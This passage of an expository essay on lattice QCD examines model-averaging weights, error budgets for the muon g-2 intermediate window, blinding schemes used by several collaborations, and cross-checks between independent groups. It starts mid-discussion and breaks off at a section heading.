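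The other two fits get equal weights whatever the data, because both pass exactly through their points and are penalized for a total of three parameters and dropped points. The data only determine whether the line through all three points is acceptable. If the statistical errors were ten times smaller, that line would have a χ² of 85 and almost no weight, and the average would be 200.12 ± 0.13, halfway between the results of the other two fits. Calculations commonly use three or four lattice spacings, and much of the weighting then comes from the penalty terms.

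Jay and Neil tested the method on invented data where they knew the answer. They first generated 160 noisy samples of a quadratic curve that starts at 1.80, and fitted polynomials of degree zero to five. The straight line received a weight of 0.33, slightly more than the correct quadratic at 0.31, and the cubic received 0.20. The average for the starting value was 1.849 ± 0.093, which still agreed with the true value. In another test they fitted a single exponential to data containing two, starting the fit at 28 different times, and the average agreed with the true energy. When they left out the penalty for dropped points, the error became much larger because fits to a few noisy late points counted too much.

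### Arguments about the weights

Researchers disagree about how much to penalize a fit for dropping a data point. Jay and Neil add two units to the AIC for each dropped point, while BMW has used a formula that adds one. In *Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (2023), Neil and Sitison argue that the one-unit formula is subtly flawed. The criterion should score how well each model predicts the same future data, but the one-unit formula scores each fit only on the points it keeps, so the scores aren't comparable. They show that with enough data, and if the kept and dropped points are uncorrelated, this formula would never rank a fit to all the points above one that drops some. The results then have larger statistical errors without being any less biased. Neil and Sitison concede that the two formulas perform similarly in many cases. In the example above, the one-unit formula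 raises the weight of the middle fit from 26.5 to 37 percent and moves the average from 200.30 to 200.29.

Following the Bayesian recipe literally would cause another problem. A Bayesian fit needs a prior for each parameter, meaning a range of values that seem plausible beforehand. Lattice analysts often choose very wide priors just to keep the fit stable. Making such a prior 100 times wider barely changes the fitted curve, but it cuts the model's probability by a factor of about 100. Jay and Neil avoid this by dropping the terms responsible, which they argue become negligible for large samples. That argument is only approximate for samples of realistic size, and *Improved information criteria for Bayesian model averaging in lattice field theory* (2022) explores several alternative criteria.

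The average also depends on which models are included, because giving every model the same starting weight favors choices that come with more variants. If one method of correcting for finite volume is compatible with 30 continuum fits and another with only 10, the first method starts with three quarters of the weight. Bazavov, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, encountered this effect in their calculation of the muon windows. They changed the starting weights for the two quantities where it mattered, including the light-quark part of the intermediate window. They also added up the final weights of all the fits that share a given choice, so that a reader can see which choices contribute most to the average.

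The most practical objection is that the average can be too confident. Kuberski and Sáez (2026), in *The ratio of gradient-flow scales*, met this problem with two lengths that groups compute from smoothed gluon fields and use for scale setting. Some groups report one length and some the other, so a precise ratio makes their results comparable. Kuberski and Sáez extrapolated the ratio to zero spacing with twelve fits. They used all five spacings or dropped the coarsest one or two, included or left out a logarithmic correction, and fitted either the ratio or its inverse. (If a quantity is a straight line in *a*², its inverse is not, and the difference is an *a*⁴ effect, so this tests for *a*⁴ terms without adding a parameter.)

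The twelve results differed by more than the weighted averages allowed for, both with the less demanding form of the AIC and with the Takeuchi criterion, a related criterion that does not assume the model is correct. When data are very precise and grid errors fairly large, as they were here, small differences in χ² can put most of the weight on a few fits. Kuberski and Sáez therefore discarded the weights for this step. They kept every fit with a p-value of at least 0.1, meaning that a correct model would fit this badly or worse at least 10 percent of the time, and chose an error large enough to cover all of those fits. The result was 0.8314, with a statistical error of 0.0010 and a continuum error of 0.0020. For a second step, where the fits mostly agreed, they returned to Takeuchi weights.

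Jay and Neil had called almost exactly this procedure crude and probably too conservative. In their tests, taking the full spread of all fits with p-values above 0.1 gave larger errors than the weighted average, which was already consistent with the true value. But their polynomial test included the true formula among the candidates. A continuum extrapolation never does, because every fit cuts off an infinite series, so I find the 2026 paper's caution easier to defend. However, choosing the method after seeing the spread is another analysis choice, and the error budget doesn't include it.

 

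Weights also only rank the listed fits against each other. In the two-dimensional sigma model described earlier, the linear form would have received nearly all the weight because it fitted the data far better, even though it was the wrong form.

It is therefore risky to read the combined error as a probability. *Critical behavior of the bosonized Schwinger model with uniform matrix product states* (2026) studies electromagnetism in one space dimension without random sampling, so the error bars on its data are themselves estimates of systematic effects, and χ² loses its usual statistical meaning. The study still averages its continuum fits with Akaike-type weights, but it is unusually explicit in calling the resulting uncertainty "a systematic estimate, not a confidence interval". The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the systematic part of any lattice error.

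### One budget, line by line

The light-quark part of the intermediate muon window is a good example because Blum and colleagues give every contribution to its error separately. They obtain 206.36 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Source of error | Size | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.44 | 51% |
| Continuum extrapolation | 0.42 | 47% |
| Correcting the simulated masses to their target values | 0.08 | 2% |
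| Slightly imperfect chiral symmetry | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Finite volume, in the correlation function | 0.01 | below 0.1% |
| Finite volume, in the pion mass | 0.00 | below 0.1% |
| Numerical smoothing of the gluon fields | 0.00 | below 0.1% |

Adding the squares of the errors and taking the square root gives a total of 0.61, or 0.3 percent. Because the errors are squared, the two largest make up nearly all of the total. Four times as many configurations would halve the statistical error, but if the continuum error stayed the same, the total would fall only to 0.48.

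The statistical error includes the scatter of the correlation function as well as the uncertainties in the lattice spacings and in the normalisation of the quark current, which the collaboration carried through the whole analysis. That may be why the error depends on the convention for isospin-symmetric QCD. In the collaboration's own convention, the result is 206.46 with a statistical error of 0.53.

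The continuum line comes from eight fits, one for each combination of current normalisation, weight function and grid-error formula (with or without a factor of α_s). The collaboration agreed on this prescription after five groups had analysed blinded data separately. The central value is the midpoint of the highest and lowest results, with no Akaike weights, and the error is half the distance between them. So the fits run from about 205.94 to 206.78, and the other six don't affect the central value or the error. This is more cautious than a weighted average of the same eight fits, but it depends entirely on which fits are included.

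For the mass corrections, the collaboration simulated extra ensembles with different pion and kaon masses, measured how the window responds, and used this to shift the result from each main ensemble to the target masses. The shifts are small, so a rough estimate of the response is enough. The chiral-symmetry line in the error budget comes from ensembles with different lengths of the fictitious fifth dimension that domain-wall quarks use.

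Blum and colleagues' finite-volume error is surprisingly small next to the one in Bazavov and colleagues' budget. Bazavov and colleagues obtained 206.90 for the same quantity, with a statistical error of 0.14 and a systematic error of 0.61. Disagreement between finite-volume correction schemes is one of the largest parts of that systematic error, because they included several schemes as variants, among them an older chiral model that differs from most of the others. Blum and colleagues used only the Hansen–Patella formula in all eight fits because they expected it to be more precise. Both choices are reasonable, but the size of the quoted error depends a lot on whether a collaboration averages over rival methods or leaves out those it considers worse.

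### The shift from the 2018 result

The new value is 3.5 higher than the collaboration's 2018 result of 202.9 ± 1.4, mostly because of the better continuum extrapolation. The difference would be 2.3 standard deviations if the two errors were independent, but they are partly correlated because the calculations share two of their three main ensembles. The update also used four times as much data on those two ensembles, which explains little of the change.

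The 2018 analysis fitted a single line through two points, so it had no spread of fits to measure, and any error for the extrapolation had to come from a judgement about the missing terms. The 2023 analysis used eight fits, whose spread could be measured. All eight lie within 0.42 of their midpoint, an eighth of the distance to the old value. The judgement about missing terms was the weakest part of the 2018 calculation, and more configurations at the same two spacings would have reduced the statistical error without moving the result much closer to the new value.

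Collaborations also use error budgets to decide how to allocate computing time. The largest error in BMW's 2017 calculation of the full hadronic vacuum polarisation came from the finite volume. By 2020 the largest came from the continuum extrapolation. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* therefore added a spacing of 0.048 fm, below the collaboration's previous finest of 0.064 fm, which took about as much computing time as the entire 2020 project. This reduced the uncertainty of the light-quark part by 37 percent. Setting the scale with the pion decay rate reduced other errors but slightly increased the one from isospin breaking.

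The new total, 715.1 ± 3.4, is 7.6 higher than the 2020 result. The significance of that shift depends on how much of the systematic error the two calculations share, which nobody knows exactly. The shift is 1.5 standard deviations if some of the systematic errors are unrelated, and 1.7 if they are fully correlated. The assumption makes little difference here, but a budget that lists only the sizes of the errors doesn't show which assumption is right.

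### Errors that no variant changes

All of these methods measure how much the answer moves when the analyst changes something. An effect that is the same in every variant adds nothing to the spread, even if it is large. Suppose a mistake in normalising the current makes all three data points in the worked example 1 percent too high. Each fit describes the data as well as before, and the weights barely change. The average rises from 200.30 to 202.30, and its error is still 0.46. The result is now five standard deviations from the true value, but the analyst can't detect this from the χ² values or the spread of the fits.

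A mistake of this kind could be a bug in code that all the variants use, a wrong lattice spacing, or a physical effect that the simulation leaves out. Quenched calculations left out quark–antiquark pairs, and no choice of fit range could restore them. Adding variants doesn't help unless they differ in whatever is causing the error. BMW's 432 analyses all used the same configurations and discretisation, so they could not have revealed a fault in either.

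Sometimes a collaboration adds an error that its earlier budget left out. In 2018 RBC/UKQCD neglected the small error, linear in the grid spacing, that comes from imperfect chiral symmetry, and used perturbation theory to estimate the effect of charm quark pairs in the vacuum. For the update it simulated both effects directly. The chiral-symmetry error turned out to be only 0.03, so leaving it out had done no harm, but the collaboration had to generate new ensembles to learn this. Comparison with experiment could have exposed a large shared error in the 2009 hadron masses, but the light-quark window has no such check because it is defined in isospin-symmetric QCD.

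## Blind analyses

An error budget also leaves out the effect of the analysts' expectations. Even when a calculation runs hundreds of fits and weights them by formula, somebody chose which fits to include, often with an expected answer in mind. Blinding tries to remove this influence. Somebody changes the data, or the formula that turns data into a result, by an amount the analysts don't know. The analysts undo the change only after they have chosen their fits, estimated their errors and fixed the whole procedure, so they can't switch to another fit if the answer looks odd.

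The method came to lattice QCD from experimental physics. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) describe several forms of it. In a search for a rare decay, experimenters can choose their selection rules without looking at the part of the data where the signal would appear. In a precision measurement, they can add an unknown number to the result. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of kaons. Its fitting program added a hidden constant and, depending on a second hidden choice, also reversed the sign of the result. The analysts could see that a change in the analysis moved the answer, but they couldn't tell whether it had gone up or down. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged scientists in other fields to adopt such methods.

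Some lattice groups were using hidden factors by 2015, when the Fermilab Lattice and MILC collaborations used one in a calculation of how a B meson decays to a pion. Since 2023, at least five collaborations have blinded calculations of the muon's hadronic vacuum polarisation. RBC/UKQCD's 2023 update of the intermediate window used the most elaborate procedure, which its paper describes in unusual detail.

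### Three random numbers

Of the two rival values that RBC/UKQCD's update might have supported, the higher was BMW's lattice result. The lower came from measurements of how often electrons and positrons annihilate into hadrons, which a known formula converts into the same quantity. To hide which of them the new data favoured, Blum and colleagues replaced the true correlation function C₀(t) with

C_b(t) = (b₀ + b₁a² + b₂a⁴) C₀(t)

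The b's are random numbers, the same on every ensemble but different for each group of analysts. The collaboration drew b₀ from a bell curve centred on 1 with a width of 0.2. It drew b₁ and b₂ uniformly from ranges that limit the change in the correlation function on the coarsest main ensemble to 5 percent from the a² term and 0.25 percent from the a⁴ term. A typical b₀ therefore shifts the window by tens of percent, whereas the total the collaboration eventually found for the window, 235.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, is only 2.7 percent above a recent value from the electron–positron data, 229.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

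One member of the collaboration ran the program that applied the factors. The program took a seed for its random number generator as input, so this person handled the seed and never directly saw the factors.

The collaboration needed three random numbers because members had already shared correlation functions from the two coarser main ensembles for the 2018 result. Any member could have divided a blinded correlation function by an old one to get the value of the bracket at one lattice spacing. If the bracket had contained only b₀, one division would have revealed it. If it had contained only b₀ and b₁, two divisions would have revealed both. With three unknowns and only two equations, nobody could calculate the factor exactly.

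However, they could have come close. Someone who ignored b₂ and solved the two equations for b₀ and b₁ would get b₀ wrong by b₂a₁²a₂², for the same reason that a straight line through two lattice spacings misses the continuum value. Even with b₂ at its limit, this error is only 0.14 percent, about a twentieth of the 2.7 percent gap between the values in dispute, plus some statistical noise. The third number prevented an exact unblinding, but a determined person could still have found out which side the result was on.

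### Five groups, five methods

The collaboration then formed five analysis groups, A to E, with no members in common. Each group received its own blinded data and a list of the lattice spacings and particle masses for each ensemble, and chose its methods without talking to the others. The groups chose quite different methods.

| Group | Formula for the grid error | Correction for finite volume |
|---|---|---|
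| A | Straight lines in *a*², for three versions of the data with small *a*⁴ effects | Hansen–Patella formula, with an extra 20% uncertainty |
| B | *a*² and *a*⁴ terms, in one fit to all ensembles | Exponential in M_πL, fitted to the data |
| C | One straight-line fit in *a*² to six points, with a shared end point | Chiral perturbation theory to bring all ensembles to M_πL = 4, then the Hansen–Patella formula |
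| D | Fits in *a*² and α_s*a*² to 18 points, with a shared end point | Exponential fitted to the data, with a 50% uncertainty, then a model of two-pion states |
| E | *a*² and *a*⁴ terms, in one fit to all ensembles | Exponential in M_πL, fitted to the data |

The groups also disagreed about which data to trust. Group C preferred one of two ways of normalising the quark current because a straight line did not fit the data from the other. Group D kept both and added a third, but dropped a straight-line fit that described one version of the current badly on the coarsest ensemble.

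When the groups had finished, they couldn't compare their answers directly because their data were blinded differently. Suppose the true value is 206 and two groups have b₀ values of 1.15 and 0.90. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first group finds about 237 and the second about 185, even if their methods are equally good. The collaboration therefore did a relative unblinding, in which two groups exchanged their blinded data sets and one ran its unchanged analysis on the other's data. If the first group then finds 186 where the second found 185, the methods differ by about half a percent, and neither group has learned the true value.

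All five results agreed within their total errors. Their statistical errors were also consistent, but their systematic errors differed because each group had varied different things. This agreement is a weaker test than agreement between independent calculations. The groups all used the same configurations, so a statistical fluctuation would have moved all five results together, and the total errors leave a generous margin for differences that come mostly from the analysis.

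### From five methods to one

After comparing results, the groups discussed what they had learned about the data. Three of their four findings concerned the two versions of the quark current. A "local" current involves a single grid point, while a "conserved" current also involves neighbouring points. The collaboration had computed correlation functions with a local current at both ends (local–local) and with one of each (local–conserved).

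The first finding was that the local–local version has much larger grid errors at short times, which noticeably affect the window. Second, a calculation in lattice perturbation theory gave grid errors about twice as large for the local–local version as for the other. Third, grid errors are large in the short-distance window, which covers times below 0.4 fm, so the groups could determine the *a*⁴ term there as well as the *a*² term. The *a*⁴ term was substantially larger for the local–local version. Fourth, the finest ensemble has a larger box, which introduces a sensitivity to volume corrections.

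These findings led to a common prescription. The collaboration would use the Hansen–Patella formula for the volume, and it would always include an *a*⁴ term for the local–local data:

local–local: c₀ + c₁a² + c₂a⁴

local–conserved: c₀ + c₃a²

Both curves must reach the same value c₀ at zero spacing. Each of the eight fits used for the published error budget therefore has four adjustable numbers for six data points.

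None of the five groups had originally used this combination. Groups A and C had drawn straight lines through local–local data, and groups B, D and E had fitted exponentials for the volume. The final result therefore came from a sixth method, which the collaboration chose after the groups had seen how their results compared. By then the blinding no longer protected against favouring methods that kept the groups in agreement, though it still protected against steering towards BMW's value or the one from electron–positron data, because nobody knew where the five results lay on the true scale.

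The collaboration then froze the prescription and carried out the absolute unblinding, giving the groups the true correlation functions. The groups reran their analyses without changes. They obtained the 206.36 for the light-quark part and a total for the window that was 3.8 standard deviations above the value from electron–positron data. RBC/UKQCD presented the numbers at a workshop in Edinburgh in 2022 and published them unchanged. Its 2018 result had been lower and further from the other recent lattice results.

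### What the blind cost

Blum and colleagues consider the procedure a success but report a drawback. The artificial *a*⁴ term could change the comparison between groups by up to 0.25 percent, because a fit without an *a*⁴ term doesn't fully remove it. For a result of 206 this is about 0.5, nearly as large as the final total error of 0.61. The published value comes from the true data, so it doesn't contain this distortion. But the groups had to choose a prescription while looking at data with the wrong curvature, and curvature was what they were arguing about. When they later ran the same analyses on the true data, central values and error estimates shifted by about as much as expected.

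The third random number thus hid at most 0.14 percent from anyone willing to use the old data, and disturbed everyone else's work by up to 0.25 percent. This trade-off would get worse in future calculations, because more ensembles of known data would by the same logic require an *a*⁶ term and so on, and Blum and colleagues point out that such terms would have less and less effect. They suggest using factors that don't depend on the lattice spacing.

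Anybody with access to the gluon configurations could have got around the blind more easily by recomputing the true correlation function. At short times, where the noise is small, this would have taken little data. The collaboration considers a blind a reasonable balance if "everybody acting in good faith is protected from psychological bias". It is meant to stop people from seeing the answer by accident or unconsciously adjusting their work to it, and it doesn't prevent deliberate unblinding.

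RBC/UKQCD simplified the scheme for its next calculation, which covered times above 1 fm. Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2024), in *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2*, multiplied each local current by a single factor that differed between groups. A script generated each factor from the group's name with a hash function (which turns text into a seemingly random number), and nobody looked at the factors. Groups A to D each did a full analysis, while group E checked quantities in which the factor cancels, such as the energies of two-pion states and the share of the correlation function that comes from the lowest states. The groups first did the relative unblinding in pairs. The collaboration then agreed on a prescription and removed the absolute blind at a joint meeting on 19 July 2024.

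With one factor, the analysts see the real grid errors and can use them to choose a continuum extrapolation. But the blind is easier to remove, so the new scheme relies even more on good faith than the old one did. The factor is the same at all times *t*, including those in the intermediate window, for which the groups had received unblinded data after the 2023 analysis. A member could have computed the intermediate window from the blinded data on one ensemble and divided by the known value to get the factor.

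### Other places to put the blind

Other collaborations hide different parts of the calculation. In *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024), Djukanovic, von Hippel and colleagues changed the weight function w(t) but not the data. The Extended Twisted Mass Collaboration altered the correlation function with what Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues describe as a time-dependent shift in *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026).

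| Calculation | What the blind changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC, 2023 | Each window result | Factor between 0.7 and 1.3 |
| Bazavov and colleagues | Normalisation of the quark current | Factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which enters the result squared |
| BMW's hybrid calculation | Each window result | A separate factor for each window |
| Djukanovic and colleagues | Weight function | Five versions, with overall factors from 0.967 to 1.057 |
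| Alexandrou and colleagues | Light-quark correlation function | A shift that varies with time |

The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations had the same problem with old data as RBC/UKQCD. In their 2023 paper, *Light-quark connected intermediate-window contributions to the muon g-2 hadronic vacuum polarization*, the correlation function at the coarsest spacing, 0.15 fm, was unchanged from a 2019 calculation. The collaborations therefore added an offset to the blinded result at that spacing, equal to that result's standard deviation times a random number between −1 and 1. The offset prevents anyone from calculating the blinding factor exactly, but it is never larger than the statistical error of that point, so dividing the blinded result by the old one would still give the factor to about the precision of the old data. Using a separate factor for each window let the collaborations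 unblind the intermediate window while still working on other quantities.

To find the effect of the mass difference between up and down quarks, Bazavov and colleagues took its ratio to the main light-quark result. A blinding factor common to both quantities would cancel and reveal the true ratio, so they also added a random number between −2 and 2, in units of 10⁻¹⁰. Their blind is a software setting that leaves the stored data unchanged, so nobody can mistakenly remove it from some files and not others. This presumably also makes peeking easier, since the true data are on the disk.

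Multiplying a correlation function by a constant factor preserves its shape, including the rate at which it falls, whereas adding a shift that varies with time generally changes the shape. But if two simulations in boxes of different sizes receive the same shift, it cancels in the difference between their results, so analysts can study the volume effect without removing the blind.

### Five weight functions

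The Mainz scheme is the most interesting of these because its blinding also tests the extrapolation. One member of the group built five modified weight functions and gave them to two colleagues who did the analysis. Each differs from the true function by an overall factor and by terms that vanish as the spacing goes to zero. Some of these terms come from replacing momenta with versions suited to a grid, and another comes from shifting the muon's mass by an amount proportional to *a*². The five results therefore follow different curves as the spacing shrinks, but they should agree at zero spacing once the overall factors are removed.

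The two analysts looked for one procedure that worked well with all five functions, and reported to the whole group every week. Before using the scheme on real data, the group had tried it on invented data with five other weight functions. The analysis returned the value the group had put in, and the five results agreed. This step is useful because it tests the procedure against a known answer, which a hidden factor alone doesn't do.

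For the relative unblinding, the group looked up the factors that put the second to fifth results on the same scale as the first. The five results agreed at zero spacing, so the group looked up the last factor and applied the frozen procedure to the true weight function. The agreement is evidence that the extrapolation can handle several kinds of grid error. But all five results use the same correlation function, so they share its statistical fluctuations and any grid errors from the simulation itself.

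The Mainz blinding scheme is fairly weak. The overall factors of the five results are 1.036, 1.057, 0.990, 0.967 and 1.028, which average 1.016. An analyst who guessed that the factors were scattered around 1 could therefore have averaged the five results and come within 1.6 percent of the true value. For comparison, the group's final total is 4.5 percent above the 2020 consensus value from electron–positron data. The true weight function is also published, and the data were unaltered, so a few lines of code would have given the answer directly. The group reports that nobody used the true function before the unblinding.

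### After the unblinding

At least two groups in the BMW collaboration analysed each part of the calculation without knowing the blinding factors, and they compared their work at every stage. A script then removed the factors, inserted the results into the manuscript and drew the plots without human help. According to *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, this procedure "guarantees that no bias was involved in obtaining the final results".

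That seems too strong given what the paper reports happened next. Several concerns came up during peer review, after the unblinding. The corrections for isospin breaking did not use quite the same time windows as the rest of the calculation. The doubts about the Omega mass also date from this stage, and they led BMW to set the scale from the pion decay rate instead. Some continuum extrapolations replaced *a*² with a measure of the mass differences between the extra copies of the pion that staggered quarks produce. BMW recomputed the isospin-breaking corrections and extrapolated in *a*² times various powers of α_s.

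The collaboration blinded the new analyses as well, and decided on the procedure before it saw the new values, though it already knew the old ones. It also enlarged the uncertainty of the long-distance part that it takes from experiment, again at the referees' request. Together, the changes raised the result by 1.0, or 0.14 percent, and increased the total error by 3 percent. The shifts are small, and the referees' questions seem to have been good ones. Still, knowing the first answer could have influenced which concerns the collaboration took most seriously and when it stopped looking for problems, and blinding the new analyses could not remove that knowledge.

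A collaboration that refused all changes after unblinding would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes have to publish a result it knew to be wrong. The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations faced a minor version of this choice in 2023, when they discovered after unblinding that they had taken one normalisation factor for their finest ensemble from the preprint of an earlier paper. They substituted the published value, which differed by about 0.1 percent, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Correcting a plain mistake in an input leaves less room for bias than choosing a new fit, but a collaboration still has to decide which inputs to recheck, and it is likely to search more thoroughly when the result is surprising.

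### The direction of a change

Most lattice blinds hide the value of the result but still show whether an analysis choice raises or lowers it. In the worked example from the discussion of extrapolations, a straight line through all three points gave 200.51, and adding an *a*⁴ term gave 200.00. Multiplying the data by a hidden factor of 1.1 changes these answers to 220.56 and 220.00. The analyst doesn't know the true value but can see that the *a*⁴ term lowers the result by a quarter of a percent.

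This matters if the analyst prefers one direction. A person who hopes for a high muon result could pick the higher option at each step without knowing the total. A simple factor protects well against a different habit, adjusting the analysis until the answer matches an expected number and then stopping. It is unknown which habit is more common among lattice physicists.

KTeV hid the sign of its result, so its analysts could not tell in which direction a change moved it. This worked because the quantity could plausibly have been positive or negative, but it would not work for the muon window, which is known to be positive. The artificial *a*² term in RBC/UKQCD's 2023 blind gave partial protection. At the coarsest spacing this term could be as large as 5 percent, more than the grid error in the worked example, so it could reverse the apparent slope of the data. Switching from *a*² to α_s*a*²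 would then move the blinded result in the opposite direction from the true one. The collaboration gave up this protection in 2024 when it changed to a single factor. That was probably still the right decision, because terms that hide the direction of a change also hide the grid errors that the analysts need to study.

### No measurement of the benefit

Nobody appears to have measured how much bias blinding removes from lattice QCD results. Blum and colleagues published a comparison between blinded and unblinded data, which shows how the artificial grid terms changed the output of fixed analyses. The groups had already made all their choices under the blind, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have chosen without it.

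The shift from RBC/UKQCD's 2018 result to its 2023 result doesn't measure the benefit of blinding either, because the better continuum extrapolation alone can explain it.

To measure the effect of blinding directly, one would give the same data to two sets of analysts, blind only one set, and compare how closely each set's results cluster around the expected value. This would require many groups or many quantities, since the five RBC/UKQCD groups differed even though all were blinded, and each full analysis takes experienced people a long time. For now, the case for blinding rests on the plausibility of the bias and on experience in other fields. That is a decent case, since a simple hidden factor takes little effort to apply, but it doesn't justify shrinking a blinded result's error bar or discounting an unblinded result by any particular amount.

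### Errors that blinding cannot catch

Blinding doesn't catch mistakes that don't depend on the analyst's expectations. If a bug caused the shared 1 percent error from the discussion of error budgets, it would be indistinguishable from a 1 percent change in all three of RBC/UKQCD's random numbers. Every group would see normal data, their results would agree well at the relative unblinding, and the error would remain in the final result.

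Blinding can even delay the discovery of such a bug. An analyst who expects about 206 and finds 230 will immediately suspect a mistake, but if the result has been multiplied by a hidden factor between 0.7 and 1.3, 230 looks unremarkable. Groups therefore need other checks while the blind is in place, such as the energies and ratios that RBC/UKQCD's group E examined, or a second person's code. During their blinded 2023 analysis, the Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations found that a bug in a data-processing script had affected about 5 percent of the correlation functions on the finest ensemble in their 2019 calculation. They found it by going through the work again, not as a result of blinding.

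Groups that analyse the same data are all affected by the same statistical fluctuations. If the 33 configurations of RBC/UKQCD's finest ensemble happened to give a high value, all five groups would have extrapolated to a value that was too high. The groups also received the same lattice spacings. To guard against a mistake in these, the collaboration had two separate sets of members determine the ensemble parameters in different ways, but this duplicate calculation would have worked just as well without blinding.

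Theory that the groups share is harder to check by duplicating the analysis. All eight fits in the final prescription use the Hansen–Patella formula and assume that grid errors follow Symanzik's expansion. If either assumption failed at the precision of the data, the blinded groups would have had no reason to notice. Their discussions may have made this slightly worse by leading them to replace several volume corrections with the one that the collaboration considered best.

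Finally, some decisions and results predate the blind. RBC/UKQCD had defined the window in 2018 and had already chosen two of its three main ensembles. About 12 percent of its 2023 total for the window came from smaller contributions that it had published in 2018, which the new blind did not cover. Djukanovic and colleagues blinded the long-distance part of their calculation and then added their earlier results for shorter times, so about 40 percent of their total was outside the new blind. These older results may be sound, but "blinded" describes only the part of each total that the analysts could not see.

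Blinding also doesn't guarantee that careful groups will agree. Alexandrou and colleagues report a difference of about 3.6 standard deviations between the blinded Mainz result for the light-quark part of the long-distance window and the result from Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC. A chance fluctuation of that size is unlikely, so at least one of the two calculations probably has an error that its error budget doesn't cover.

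## Comparisons between independent groups

The difference of 3.6 standard deviations in the long-distance window became apparent only because two collaborations had calculated the same quantity. Apart from experiment, comparison with another group is the main way to catch an error shared by all of a collaboration's analyses, and it works only if the other group hasn't made the same error.

### Why the discretisation matters

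In the earlier extrapolation example, the *a*⁴ term made a straight line through two spacings reach 200.93 instead of the true value of 200. The coefficient of that term depends on the discretisation, so a second group using the same discretisation and spacings would get the same wrong value. If the second group's discretisation instead had an *a*⁴ term of the same size but the opposite sign, its line would reach 199.07. The two results would then differ by 0.9 percent, and if each had an error of 0.2 percent, both groups would know that something was wrong.

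Two discretisations could have similar *a*⁴ terms by chance, but this becomes less likely with each additional discretisation that gives the same answer. Aoki and colleagues say that consistency between different formulations adds significantly to their confidence in a result.

The argument covers only errors that come from the grid. Changing the discretisation does not address errors from a box that is too small, a badly chosen fit range or a faulty conversion to standard conventions. Both long disagreements described below arose at such later steps, and in each, several groups agreed on numbers that now look wrong.

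### How independent the groups are

Suppose four groups calculate the same quantity. Each result has its own 1 percent error, plus a 1 percent error that all four share because they use a common ingredient, for a total of 1.4 percent. If the four results were fully independent, their average would have an error of 0.7 percent. Because of the shared error, it is actually 1.1 percent, and adding more groups that use the same ingredient could not bring it below 1 percent. The results would also scatter by only about 1 percent, less than their quoted errors, so their agreement would look particularly reassuring.

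Lattice groups share many ingredients, most obviously the ensembles. Tsang (2025), in *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics*, mentions a calculation by the χQCD collaboration that uses "overlap" quarks, a discretisation with very good chiral symmetry, on configurations generated with domain-wall quarks. Its grid errors differ from those of an ordinary domain-wall calculation, but a domain-wall group that used the same configurations would share its statistical fluctuations.

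Groups also share software and people. Both collaborations in the two-nucleon dispute described below use QUDA, a library that runs lattice calculations on graphics processors. André Walker-Loud co-wrote both the 2012 paper that reported bound states and the 2026 papers that find none. Shared software is arguably the smaller worry, since the library's many users also test it.

Some shared inputs come from theory. If two groups set the scale with the measured mass of the Omega baryon, they share an experimental error that is too small to matter. But many groups use *w*₀, a length computed from smoothed gluon fields. No experiment can measure *w*₀, so its value in femtometres has to come from previous lattice calculations, and a group that adopts a published value also adopts its error. Shared inputs also include formulas, such as the Hansen–Patella correction for finite volume.

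Knowing other groups' results can bias even a group with its own code and ensembles, and this link between groups is the hardest to trace. Blinding reduces this risk, though few of the older calculations discussed here are known to have used it.

### The muon calculations agree

The best recent success of comparison between groups is the calculation of the muon's hadronic vacuum polarisation. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began. Older lattice results had errors so large that they agreed with both the value from electron–positron data and the higher value needed to explain the muon's measured magnetism. In 2020 BMW published the first lattice result with an error below one percent. It was significantly higher than the long-accepted electron–positron value, and at that point a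 mistake by BMW was a reasonable explanation.

The intermediate window let other groups test part of the result without having to control the noise in the long-time data. For the light-quark part of the window, the domain-wall result of Blum and colleagues (206.36 ± 0.61) and the staggered result of Bazavov and colleagues (206.90 ± 0.63) differ by 0.54, or about 0.3 percent, which is less than their combined error of 0.9. Many other collaborations have calculated the same window, and Stokes and colleagues call the agreement excellent.

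Other groups did not confirm BMW's result for the full contribution until 2024, when the Mainz group and RBC/UKQCD published results that agreed with it but had larger errors. In 2025 the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group that publishes the reference prediction, switched from electron–positron data to a lattice average for this contribution.

| Source | Full contribution (10⁻¹⁰) |
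|---|---|
| Theory Initiative 2020, from electron–positron data | 693.1 ± 4.0 |
| Theory Initiative 2025, lattice average | 713.2 ± 6.1 |
| BMW's hybrid calculation | 715.1 ± 3.4 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues | 714.9 ± 8.1 |

The last result comes from the Extended Twisted Mass Collaboration, which uses twisted-mass quarks, a variant of Wilson's discretisation, at four lattice spacings from 0.049 to 0.079 fm. It differs from the lattice average by only 1.7, whereas the two errors imply a typical difference of about 10, but a single match this close could easily be luck.

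The two numbers are also not fully independent. Alexandrou and colleagues calculated the contribution in isospin-symmetric QCD and then added the Theory Initiative's correction for isospin breaking, 0.1 ± 3.4, because their own calculation of that correction is still in progress. An error in this correction would shift both totals by the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal it. The correction's uncertainty accounts for about 18 percent of the variance of the 714.9. BMW's hybrid result has a different dependence, since it takes a small long-distance part from electron–positron data, in an energy range where the experiments agree with one another.

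Predictions of the muon's magnetic moment that use lattice results now match the measurement, with BMW's differing by 0.5 standard deviations. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of the lattice calculations, because undiscovered particles could also contribute to the measured value. Newer electron–positron data from the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk conflict strongly with earlier measurements, so the value that BMW seemed to contradict in 2020 is now uncertain.

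### Agreeing on what to compare

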